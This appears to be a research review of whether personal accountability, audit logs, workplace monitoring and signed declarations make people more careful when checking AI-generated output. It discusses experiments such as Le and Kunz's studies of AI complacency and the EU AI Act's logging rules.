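*Do the Right Thing*, a study of staff from several advertising agencies, suggests that the effect of accountability depends on whom people answer to. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led people to stress whatever was acceptable to those they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. A reviewer who answers to a sales director may therefore let more errors through, while one who answers to a cautious compliance officer may reject more sound work.

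The student also knows the interview is coming soon, whereas a reviewer may wait months for a question about a contract, or never get one. Wilkins's sessions took about 45 minutes, and he found no research on how long the effects of accountability last. A student who gives a poor explanation is a little embarrassed, but a reviewer may lose a bonus or a job. The higher stakes could make her more careful, or make her hide mistakes that her colleagues could have learned from.

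Cummings expects accountability in complex systems to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision to limit loafing. But she thinks people may treat the computer as another member of the group and unload responsibility onto it. If so, a reviewer working alone with an AI system may still feel only partly responsible.

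A manager could copy the useful parts of the experiments fairly easily. She could tell reviewers in advance that each month someone with no stake in the answers will pick a few of their decisions and ask how they checked the document. The sample should include rejections as well as approvals, because reviewers who only have to explain approvals can avoid the interview by objecting to everything that looks doubtful.

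## Does personal responsibility help people catch errors in AI output?

The students and pilots in the flight experiments could check an aid's advice by looking at a gauge. Office workers now approve posts, reports and letters written by AI systems, and can check them only by comparing each statement with the facts. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants to test whether people check such output more carefully when they feel accountable for checking it.

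### Four posts for a clothing shop

About 200 people took part in the first experiment, Study 1A. They imagined working for a marketing agency whose client, a local clothing shop, wanted social media posts. They read the shop's opening hours and learned that it offered in-person pickup for online orders and free shipping on orders over $50. They then read four AI-written posts and accepted or rejected each one. Two posts were accurate. The other two contained false claims, one that the shop never closed and one that shipping was free on every order.

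The researchers told the high-accountability group that they were responsible for verifying everything thoroughly, had to submit the posts to their manager for review, and had to justify their decisions before anything went to the client. They told the low-accountability group that they were responsible only for basic verification and that the posts could go to the client without the manager seeing them.

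These instructions differ in more than accountability. Someone who does as she is told will check more when told to verify thoroughly, even if she expects no questions afterwards. The manager's review might have led the high-accountability group to check less, because they, unlike the low-accountability group, knew that someone else would read the posts after them and may have felt dispensable.

Le and Kunz looked for what they call AI complacency, in which people deliberately neglect to check AI output. People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency did not reliably affect whether they accepted the accurate posts. The researchers concluded that a lack of accountability makes people complacent, and that complacent people let errors through.

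The same pattern appeared in the next two experiments. In Study 1B, 160 people who worked in retail checked an AI-written summary of customer feedback, which wrongly reported that customers liked the colour options. In Study 2, about 240 people checked a car dealer's promotional email, which wrongly said that an online-only deal was also available in the showroom.

### Feeling accountable and being made accountable

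The researchers decided which instructions each person got, so comparing the two groups would show whether the instructions helped people catch errors. They don't report that comparison in the article, or how many people in each group accepted the false output. They do report that the instructions changed how accountable people felt. In the rest of the analysis, they use people's own ratings of accountability, regardless of group, to predict complacency and acceptance.

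This raises the same doubt as the pilots' reports of feeling accountable, since conscientious people may feel accountable whatever they are told. In Study 1A, the instructions barely changed how accountable people felt. The high-accountability group rated their accountability at 6.07 on average and the low-accountability group at 5.63, so even people with permission to do a basic check felt highly accountable. The gap was wider among the retail workers (6.03 and 4.87) and widest in Study 2 (6.32 and 3.56).

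The published coefficients still allow a rough estimate of how much feeling accountable mattered. The table shows the estimated change in a person's chance of accepting a piece of false output, starting from 50%, if she feels one point less accountable. Part of the change runs through complacency, as the researchers proposed, and the rest reflects a direct link between accountability and acceptance.

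| False output | Change through complacency, in percentage points | Direct change | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop never closes (Study 1A) | +4.0 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Free shipping on every order (Study 1A) | +3.5 | −7.0 | −3.5 |
| Customers liked the colours (Study 1B) | +2.7 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Deal valid in the showroom (Study 2) | +2.5 | +2.0 | +4.5 |

All the effects through complacency are statistically significant, but none of the direct effects are. With both combined, people who felt less accountable were slightly more likely to accept some of the false output and slightly less likely to accept the false shipping offer, but these differences are so small that they could easily be chance.

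If the retail workers rated their accountability from 1 to 7, the coefficients also imply that an average member of either group had about a 54% chance of accepting the false summary. This estimate assumes that the instructions affected people only by changing how accountable they felt, so it would miss any extra checking people did just because the instructions said to.

The link between complacency and accepting errors is better established but less surprising. The researchers measured complacency rather than assigned it, so the link shows that people who neglect to check accept more errors. These three experiments offer only weak evidence that a manager could get those people to check by making them accountable.

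How ready the retail workers felt to use AI predicted their decisions more strongly. With each extra point on the readiness scale, the odds of accepting the false summary roughly doubled, so a 50% chance of accepting it would become about 67%. Years of experience in retail made no reliable difference.

### Busy people, shared work and answering for results

The three remaining experiments varied people's working conditions. In Study 3, participants handled a refund request from a customer whose charger was missing, but the AI-written report did not mention the missing charger. Some participants read a detailed version of the refund procedure, and others read a simple one. Some also heard that they had several other urgent tasks.

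People who felt less accountable were clearly more complacent only when the procedure was detailed and they had other urgent work. In the other three combinations, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits Cymek's control room, where checking took time away from other jobs, and suggests that accountability matters most when other pressing work tempts a reviewer to skip the check. But the participants only read that they had other tasks and did not have to do them, so they had no real reason to rush.

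Participants in Study 3 also accepted or rejected the faulty report, but the published analysis covers only their complacency and their willingness to check AI output. Those who felt less accountable were less willing to check. The published results are therefore evidence about effort, or at least intended effort, but don't show how many people noticed the missing charger.

In Study 4, which looked at teamwork, participants scheduled clinic appointments with an AI assistant that left out a break the doctor had asked for. More complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output when their work was closely tied to their colleagues' work, but complacency made no reliable difference when they worked independently. Le and Kunz suggest that people who already want to skip a check find it easier to do so when they can assume that someone else on the team will look.

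That would again be dispensability, but the instructions allow other explanations. The researchers told people in the interdependent group that a mistake could disrupt the whole team, and told the others that a mistake would hardly matter. The groups therefore differed in how serious they were told an error would be, as well as in whether they had colleagues. People with average complacency were about equally willing to check in both groups, so teamwork did not make everyone careless.

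In Study 5, participants handled a warranty claim for a television. The diagnostic report said the fault might be in the set, but the AI-written letter attributed it to the customer's electricity supply. Some participants were accountable for following the company's claims procedure, whatever the result, and others for the outcome, including the customer's satisfaction and the company's interests. Complacent participants were more inclined to make commission errors when they were accountable for the procedure, but not when they were accountable for the outcome.

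This seems to contradict the research that favours process accountability, but the studies may have held people accountable for different things. In Study 5 they had to follow a procedure, and a person can complete every step of a procedure without asking whether the letter is true. Skipping that question would be harder for someone who had to explain how she decided to blame the customer's electricity supply.

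Being responsible for the outcome did not clearly make people less inclined to make errors on average, either. It weakened the link between complacency and errors, but that would help an employer only if it also reduced the errors. A company saves money when it refuses a valid warranty claim, so an employee responsible for the company's interests may have a reason not to correct the false letter.

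### A warning or a duty

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared telling people they were responsible with telling them that the system made mistakes. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. They did this twice, once for a marketing job and once for a job running a psychosocial facility.

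Each set of ratings contained three mistakes. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it did not recognise an Austrian or German academic title. To find these mistakes, participants had to click through from the overview to the pages about each applicant's background. They could also read transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

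Everyone read basic instructions about the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning.

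| Average | Basic instructions only | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first task | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed background pages opened, second task | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Seconds spent on transcripts, second task | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
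| Rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read the warning checked more than the basic group on some measures, but those who read about their responsibility did not check reliably more on any. Neither message helped people choose better applicants.

The message about responsibility may have been too weak. People who read it agreed only moderately that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the basic group). The message also focused on a legal duty, which gives people a reason to check but no reason to suspect an error. In an earlier flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, which Kupfer and colleagues describe, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify.

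The extra checking may have failed to improve the choices because the task was easy. Even people with only the basic instructions chose, on average, more than four of the five right applicants. The warning also led people to check the wrong material in the second task. The only reliable increase in checking was in the chatbot transcripts, which could not have revealed the dashboard's mistakes. Yet people who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher than the basic group did, so the extra effort seems to have increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

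Across all the participants, those who opened more background pages did choose better applicants, though able or interested people may simply do both.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes an experiment that compares randomly assigned groups, which avoids one of the problems in the other experiments. Some participants learn, before they decide, that they will be accountable. In a previous experiment with Dutch participants, the two researchers had found that people tend to follow an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matches their stereotypes. The conference abstract gives no results for the new experiment, and the researchers do not appear to have published any. The results would show whether accountability makes people question advice they are glad to hear, which a reviewer has to do when a convenient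 AI summary is wrong.

### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on what affects how many errors people catch, though it did not make anyone accountable. The researchers paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

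The researchers varied three things. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the rest saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

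Having to type in the right value, rather than just tick a box, made people object less, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The extra work apparently made people more reluctant to object without making them better at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

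Workplaces often require similar extra work in the name of accountability. Reviewers who must write a paragraph to justify each rejection but can approve with a click have an incentive to approve. Beck and colleagues wonder whether loan officers accept an AI's credit recommendations to avoid documenting a rejection. They suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another correct them.

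The bonus did not meaningfully change accuracy, perhaps because it was small and nine in ten workers would not get it. The workers may also have been doing their best already. Le and Kunz cite a 2024 paper by Haduong and Smith as evidence that higher stakes can improve decisions made with AI, so a more attractive or attainable reward might have helped.

Seeing three wrong figures at the start, rather than three correct ones, didn't help people catch later errors either. This is a little surprising, because Kupfer and colleagues' warning did get people to check more. But the online workers had to notice the early errors themselves, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had judged the figures correctly.

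The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. The more sceptical workers caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also tended to object to more correct figures. The retail workers who felt ready to use AI and accepted a false summary fit the same pattern. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't vary them, so the results don't show that a manager could improve accuracy by making staff distrust AI.

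How often people caught errors also depended on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but 79% of people rejected it. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know about two different ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and making them personally responsible would not have taught them this.

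### Is it safer to agree with the machine?

Some legal scholars and ethicists worry that accountability might make people defer to the machine, which would be worse than failing to make them check more. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm has rated high risk, and the defendant commits another crime. The judge has to explain why she overruled a score that is on record. If she follows the algorithm and it is wrong, she can point to the score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), set out this argument and tested part of it.

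Some evidence suggests that concern about blame affects whether officials follow an algorithm's recommendation. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that judges were about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. She suggested that the judges expected less blame if things went wrong after they followed the recommendation. They may also simply have found it informative. In a magazine article about AI, a school therapist said he would be unlikely to contradict a system that rated a student as possibly suicidal, because he could be liable.

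Ozer and colleagues asked whether the public spreads blame in this way. In their first study, nearly 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had followed or overruled the advice. Respondents then said how much they blamed each party involved.

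People blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed the algorithm (by about 9% of the length of the scale) or overruled it (by about 6%) than when he had decided alone. The difference between following and overruling could have been due to chance. People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. In a second study, with 1,423 people, neither following nor overruling the algorithm made a significant difference to how much people blamed the judge.

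Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do his own job, while others blamed him if he ignored it. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. A reviewer whose manager has great faith in the company's new AI system may therefore be right to think that overruling it is risky.

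The experiments weaken the argument that an algorithm shields people from blame, but they don't show that officials know this. A judge who wrongly believes the public will forgive her for following an algorithm still has a reason to follow it. Reviewers also usually answer to employers, clients or courts, who may assign blame differently from survey respondents.

In every version of the story, too, the judge let the driver go and someone died. If he had followed a recommendation of prison, there would have been no accident to blame him for, and nobody would have found out whether the driver would have offended again. Following a machine's cautious recommendation is safe for the person deciding, because the resulting mistakes rarely come to light. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects every sentence that an AI checking tool flags is unlikely to be blamed, at least until someone complains about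 the delays.

Aschauer describes an online experiment in which experienced managers took advice on sales forecasts. The managers used the advice mainly to make their forecasts more accurate when they could not share responsibility with an adviser, but focused on sharing responsibility when they could. They preferred to share it with human advisers, whom others could blame, unless they saw algorithms as socially competent.

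This is an argument for giving each check to one named person. If a contract needs two signatures, each reviewer can blame the other, and may find that easier than blaming the AI that wrote the draft. However, many AI systems now converse politely, explain themselves and apologise for mistakes. If reviewers come to see such a system as socially competent, they may start sharing responsibility with it as they would with a colleague.

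### Rejecting sound work

Fear of blame could also make reviewers object too often. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla expected accountability to make people harder on algorithms than on human advisers. They reasoned that people examine advice more critically when they are more accountable, and that they forgive an algorithm's imperfections less readily than a human's. If they are right, an accountable reviewer might trust a mostly accurate algorithm less than a human adviser with the same record, and might reject good output because she knows the system sometimes errs.

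Only one of Le and Kunz's six experiments could have shown whether accountability also makes people reject accurate output. In Study 1A, people who felt more accountable were no more likely to reject the two accurate posts, and were slightly less likely to in the published figures. That is mildly reassuring, though the posts were short and people could compare them with a few facts they had just read. In the other five experiments, the only piece of AI output was faulty, so a participant who rejected it without reading it would have looked vigilant.

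The job applicant experiment can't settle the question either. Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so stricter participants couldn't reject more of them.

Wrongful rejection matters more when the AI is rarely wrong. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who marked all seven as incorrect without looking would have been right 57% of the time. The workers' actual accuracy was only about ten percentage points higher. Suppose a sceptical reviewer flags 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures than a trusting colleague, and also 10 points more of the correct ones. At that experiment's error rate, the sceptic would judge slightly more figures correctly overall. If only 5% of figures were wrong, the sceptic would catch one extra error in every 200 figures and wrongly reject 19 more correct ones.

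Those 19 rejections might still be worthwhile if a missed error could poison a patient, but they might waste time if it would only misstate the colour of a shirt. An employer needs both numbers to decide, and most of these experiments report only one or neither.

A trial registered by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, should help answer this question. About 400 participants are to forecast product demand, most of them with advice from an AI tool. The researchers tell some that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. Another experiment of the same size is meant to separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date in December 2027.

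The researchers will measure how far people move towards the AI's advice. Someone who first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees the AI predict 140 and settles on 130 has moved three-quarters of the way. The researchers will also compare each final forecast with the true demand. If accountable people rely on the AI less, this comparison can show whether they are avoiding its mistakes or rejecting good advice.

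## Do audit logs make reviewers more careful?

Employers seldom interview reviewers about their decisions, but most review software can keep a record of them. An audit log usually contains the reviewer's name, the time and the decision. Some systems also record how long she had the document open and which pages she viewed. An entry for an AI-drafted contract summary might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
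|---|---|
| Reviewer | Maria Keller |
| Document | Contract summary 2291 |
| Opened | 14:02 |
| Approved | 14:07 |
| Pages of the summary viewed | 3 of 3 |
| Original contract opened | No |

If the summary gives a notice period of 30 days but the contract specifies 90, the log entry would look the same as it would for a correct summary. The log identifies Keller but gives her manager no standard for judging her work.

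The last line is more informative than the others because, unless Keller had seen the contract somewhere else, she can't have compared the two notice periods. Even if the line read "Yes", she might never have found the right clause. A log can show that a reviewer skipped a check, but not that she understood what she read. The local counsel in the Kansas patent case read both briefs but checked none of their citations, so a log of pages viewed would have shown nothing wrong.

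The manager gets a standard when someone audits the summaries against the contracts. She learns little from a handful of audits, because even a careless reviewer's approvals are mostly sound if the AI is mostly right. Suppose 5% of the summaries a careless reviewer approves contain a serious error, compared with 1% for a careful one. An auditor who rereads ten approvals from each has about a 40% chance of finding an error the careless reviewer missed and a 10% chance of finding one the careful reviewer missed. If he rereads 50 from each, he will find an average of 2.5 missed errors for the careless reviewer and 0.5 for the careful one. He should also reread some rejections. Seeded errors can also supply a standard.

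### Reminders on the screen

If people expect an audit, a log might also change what they do before anyone reads it. Vance, Lowry and Eggett tested this idea on people's willingness to misuse confidential records. In their first study, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013), students read about a hypothetical computer system. The descriptions varied in whether the system identified its users, logged their actions, exposed them to audits or showed who else was online. Each feature made students less willing to break the rules on access to records.

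The follow-up, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015), used a real system. The participants were 318 employees of a large private American university who worked with its student records. Each read a story about a colleague who broke the privacy rules. In one, a woman asks a clerk, Tom, for her husband's transcript because her husband is travelling and has applications due that day, and Tom gives it to her.

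The employees then saw four mock-ups of the system's login screen. The researchers varied which of four elements appeared on it. After each mock-up, the employees estimated how likely they would be to do what the colleague had done, from 0% to 100%, and rated how accountable they would feel. The table shows the average effect of each element. Accountability scores range from 3 to 21.

| Element on the screen | Fall in stated chance of breaking the rule, in percentage points | Rise in feeling accountable |
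|---|---|---|
| Employee's own photo, name and job title | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| Sign that the system logs activity | 2.3 | 1.21 |
| Sign that someone evaluates activity | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Sign that colleagues are online | 1.3 | 0.32 |

All these effects are statistically significant. By the published figures, employees put their chance of breaking the rule at about 14% when they saw none of the elements and about 7% when they saw all four, so the chance halved but was low to begin with. The effects in the student study were three to six times as large, if it used the same scale. The university's employees had all completed privacy training, which may have reduced the screens' effect.

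Vance and colleagues also explored whether the elements worked better in combination. In one analysis, signs of logging and of evaluation together reduced people's willingness to break the rule by more than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the idea that a record matters more when someone will judge it. The photo and the log together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the extra benefit of combining the log with evaluation disappeared when the researchers tested a model with more combinations, so the evidence that the two reinforce each other is weak.

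Participants could probably also guess what the researchers hoped to find. Each saw four versions of the same screen, with labels showing which elements were present or missing. Someone who notices that the label for auditing has changed from absent to present may lower her answer because she thinks the researchers expect it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured intentions, not what people did in the real system.

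Even if the screens do stop people from misusing records, reviewers face a different problem. Tom can follow the rule just by deciding not to hand over the transcript, but a reviewer who decides to be careful still has to find the wrong notice period. Tom also has more reason to fear the log, because it can show that he opened the husband's file, while a reviewer's missed error is recorded as an ordinary approval.

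The study also can't show whether accountable staff become too strict. Every story described a violation, so a clerk who refused all requests, including legitimate ones, would have given the ideal answers.

### What happens when employers monitor people

Research on actual performance is less encouraging. *Electronic performance monitoring* means using technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs, from counting keystrokes to tracking nurses' locations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combines 73 samples with 17,512 people in total. The table gives some of its comparisons between monitored and unmonitored people. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the two groups are the same size.

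| Outcome | Correlation with being monitored (95% confidence interval) | Monitored people in 100 who score above the average unmonitored person |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, all measures | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 54 |
| Performance of the task itself | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 59 |
| Stress and strain | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 65 |

Monitored people did slightly better at their tasks in this early version of the analysis. Across all performance measures combined, including learning and helpfulness at work, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The rise in stress was larger and more consistent.

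The final version included more studies and was less favourable to monitoring. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in a meta-analysis of 70 samples, also found more stress and no gain in performance. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

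An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions. Some people may work harder because they expect someone to notice, while others may resent being measured and do less. The reason employers give for monitoring may matter too. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for administrative or safety purposes went with better performance (a correlation of 0.16), but monitoring without a stated purpose did not (−0.07). The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may not be real. Still, a manager loses nothing by telling reviewers what a log is for, and Ravid and colleagues found that people had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was open and less invasive.

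These results don't rule out a benefit for reviewers. The meta-analyses pool many kinds of work, and an effect on careful checking could disappear in the average. They also compare monitoring with no monitoring, whereas the loafing experiments varied whether anyone could judge a person's work. An employer may collect keystrokes without learning whether the work was right. If so, the lack of any gain in performance is what we would expect from the loafing experiments.

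To settle the question, researchers would have to log the decisions of some reviewers of AI output and not others, then compare how many errors each group catches and how much sound work it rejects. None of the experiments on AI output in the last section did this.

### When minutes and clicks become the goal

If the log records time and clicks, reviewers may increase both without checking more carefully. Suppose a manager investigates every approval that takes less than three minutes. A reviewer who used to approve a summary after one minute can leave it open while she answers her email. Her colleague, who can check a simple summary properly in two minutes, has to wait another minute before approving it. The review times in the log would improve, but neither reviewer would catch more errors.

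This example is invented, and none of the studies above measured how often reviewers do such things. But earlier experiments show that time and clicks can be a poor guide to accuracy even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. The students who followed the robot inspector took about as long as those working alone but seemed to find fewer defects. The people warned about the recruitment dashboard spent extra time on transcripts that could not have revealed its mistakes, and a manager who saw only the logs would have taken that time as a sign of care.

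In Cymek's control room, by contrast, clicks were a good measure of effort, because opening the two raw readings was most of the check. If a reviewer can confirm a citation only by opening the case in a legal database, a log of which cases she opened is worth keeping. Unlike a log of how long they had the motion open, it would have exposed the lawyers in the Pennsylvania case, provided the database was the only place they could have looked.

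An employer could also ask reviewers to record something they can learn only by checking, such as the number of the contract clause that gives the notice period. This is harder to fake than a click, and an auditor can verify it in seconds. The request should apply to approvals as well as rejections, since online workers in a study by Beck and colleagues objected less when only rejections required extra work.

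Keeping such a record takes time, though, and reviewers can also learn to fill it in without reviewing carefully. A reviewer who has to enter one clause number per summary may look up only that clause. If it covers the notice period, the employer would have good evidence that the reviewer checked that period, but none that they checked the renewal date.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Employers may soon have to keep some logs under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whether or not the logs make people more careful. The Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A system that only summarises commercial contracts would not normally count as high-risk.

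The rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and the later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

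Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must allow its provider and users to monitor how it operates. The logs mainly record what the system does, and for most high-risk systems Article 12 does not require them to name the person who checked the output or to record whether that person was right.

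Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for an audit prompted by a complaint. If a rejected job applicant sues after nine months, the employer may already have deleted the record of how the system rated her. Employers can keep logs for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

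The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act prohibits acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the most likely users may be exempt. The Act's preamble adds that the system's operator can be one of the two, and that it could be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically.

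That record may not show how independent the two verifications were. Suppose each checker, working independently, would wrongly confirm 10 of every 100 false matches. Both would confirm only one of the 100. But if the second checker accepts whatever the first has confirmed, all 10 get through, and an innocent person may be questioned by the police. The log would contain two names in either case. Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second checker may see the first one's answer. Cymek and Manzey's inspectors checked much less when they could see the ratings of a partner who was nearly always right. An organisation that wants two independent checks could hide the first answer until the second person has entered her own, and log when each answer became visible.

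## Does signing one's name make a check more careful?

A log records a reviewer's name automatically, but she has to sign an approval herself. Signing might make her more careful in three ways. It identifies her to anyone who reads the form. Signing beneath a sentence such as "I have compared this summary with the contract" also reminds her of her duty just before she approves. And signing can make her liable, so she may lose money or a licence if the statement is false.

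Signing a brief in an American federal court identifies the lawyer, reminds her of her duties and exposes her to a penalty. If she then checks her citations, nobody can tell which of the three made her do it. Employers need to know, because many of them only add a name field to an approval form, which identifies the reviewer but doesn't remind her of her duties or expose her to a penalty.

### Signing at the top of a form

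The best-known claim about signatures comes from Shu and four colleagues, who reported in 2012 that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top, before writing anything else, than if they sign at the bottom. They reasoned that a signature at the bottom reminds people to be honest only after they have had the chance to lie.

*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) gives the published results of the three experiments. In the first, 101 students solved number puzzles for a dollar each and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Of the students who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second experiment, with 60 students, found an effect in the same direction. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, and those who signed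 at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. The higher mileage looked like a sign of honesty, since people who drive more usually pay more for insurance.

Governments began to redesign forms. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 people, and none found a benefit from signing first. The team included all five authors from the original paper. Their sixth study repeated the original paper's first experiment with 1,235 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect one-seventh as large as the original.

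Kristal and colleagues also found in the insurance data that, before the experiment began, the cars of customers who would later sign at the top had about 15,000 fewer miles on their odometers than the other customers' cars. With so many customers, random assignment should have given the two groups nearly equal mileage.

In 2021, Data Colada, a blog on research methods, presented strong evidence that the problem was fabricated data, not faulty randomisation. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The new readings showed no sign of the rounding that is normal when people write down large numbers. Half of the earlier readings were near copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). Two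 years later, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who write the blog, reported signs that someone had also moved rows of data between conditions in the first experiment.

The retracted paper was mainly about where people sign. Even if its results had been sound, they would have supported moving a signature, but not necessarily adding one. Kristal and colleagues say they have too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing.

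### Promising to tell the truth

Dunaiev and Khadjavi (2021), in *Collective Honesty?*, compared signing with not signing. They had 127 students in Kiel solve number puzzles for 50 cents each, alone or in pairs, and put the worksheets through a shredder that secretly left the answers legible. The students then wrote their scores on a receipt and paid themselves from an envelope. Every receipt had a space for their names. Some also had a declaration at the top that the student had filled it in truthfully, with a signature line.

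| | Overstated their score, no declaration | Overstated their score, signed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | 9 of 23 | 2 of 20 |
| Pairs | 7 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

All the students had to give their names, and nobody mentioned a penalty, so identification and liability can't explain the difference. The reminder, or the promise that went with it, probably explains it. But the numbers are so small that one more dishonest signer in either row would have made that row's difference statistically insignificant.

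A much larger experiment suggests that the wording matters. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, in an online game where they could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no reliable difference. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so an employer can't assume that a declaration it writes will have any effect.

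People in these experiments already knew the truth and only had to decide whether to report it. An oath might likewise stop a reviewer from claiming to have done a check she skipped, so that she either does it or refuses to sign, but it can't help her find an error she has missed.

The declaration in the 2012 paper had people state that they had carefully examined the form and that it was correct to the best of their knowledge and belief. A reviewer who has opened nothing could truthfully sign the second statement, since she knows of no error, but not the first. An employer who wants the signature to encourage checking should therefore ask reviewers to state what they did.

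### Auditors who sign and auditors on a list

Company audits are closer to reviewing, because an auditor checks accounts that someone else has prepared. The Companies Act 2006 requires the partner who leads an audit to sign the report "in his own name", as quoted in the Financial Reporting Council's *Amanda Nightingale Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct*. The requirement to name the partner took effect on 6 April 2008, according to *Partner industry specialization and audit pricing in the United Kingdom* (2019). Under the Act, the role does not add to the partner's civil liability, so the British rule mainly tests identification and the reminder together.

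*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after the partner in charge had to sign the audit report by name. It also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. After the change, companies' accounts had fewer signs of manipulated earnings, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, which record a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose significantly.

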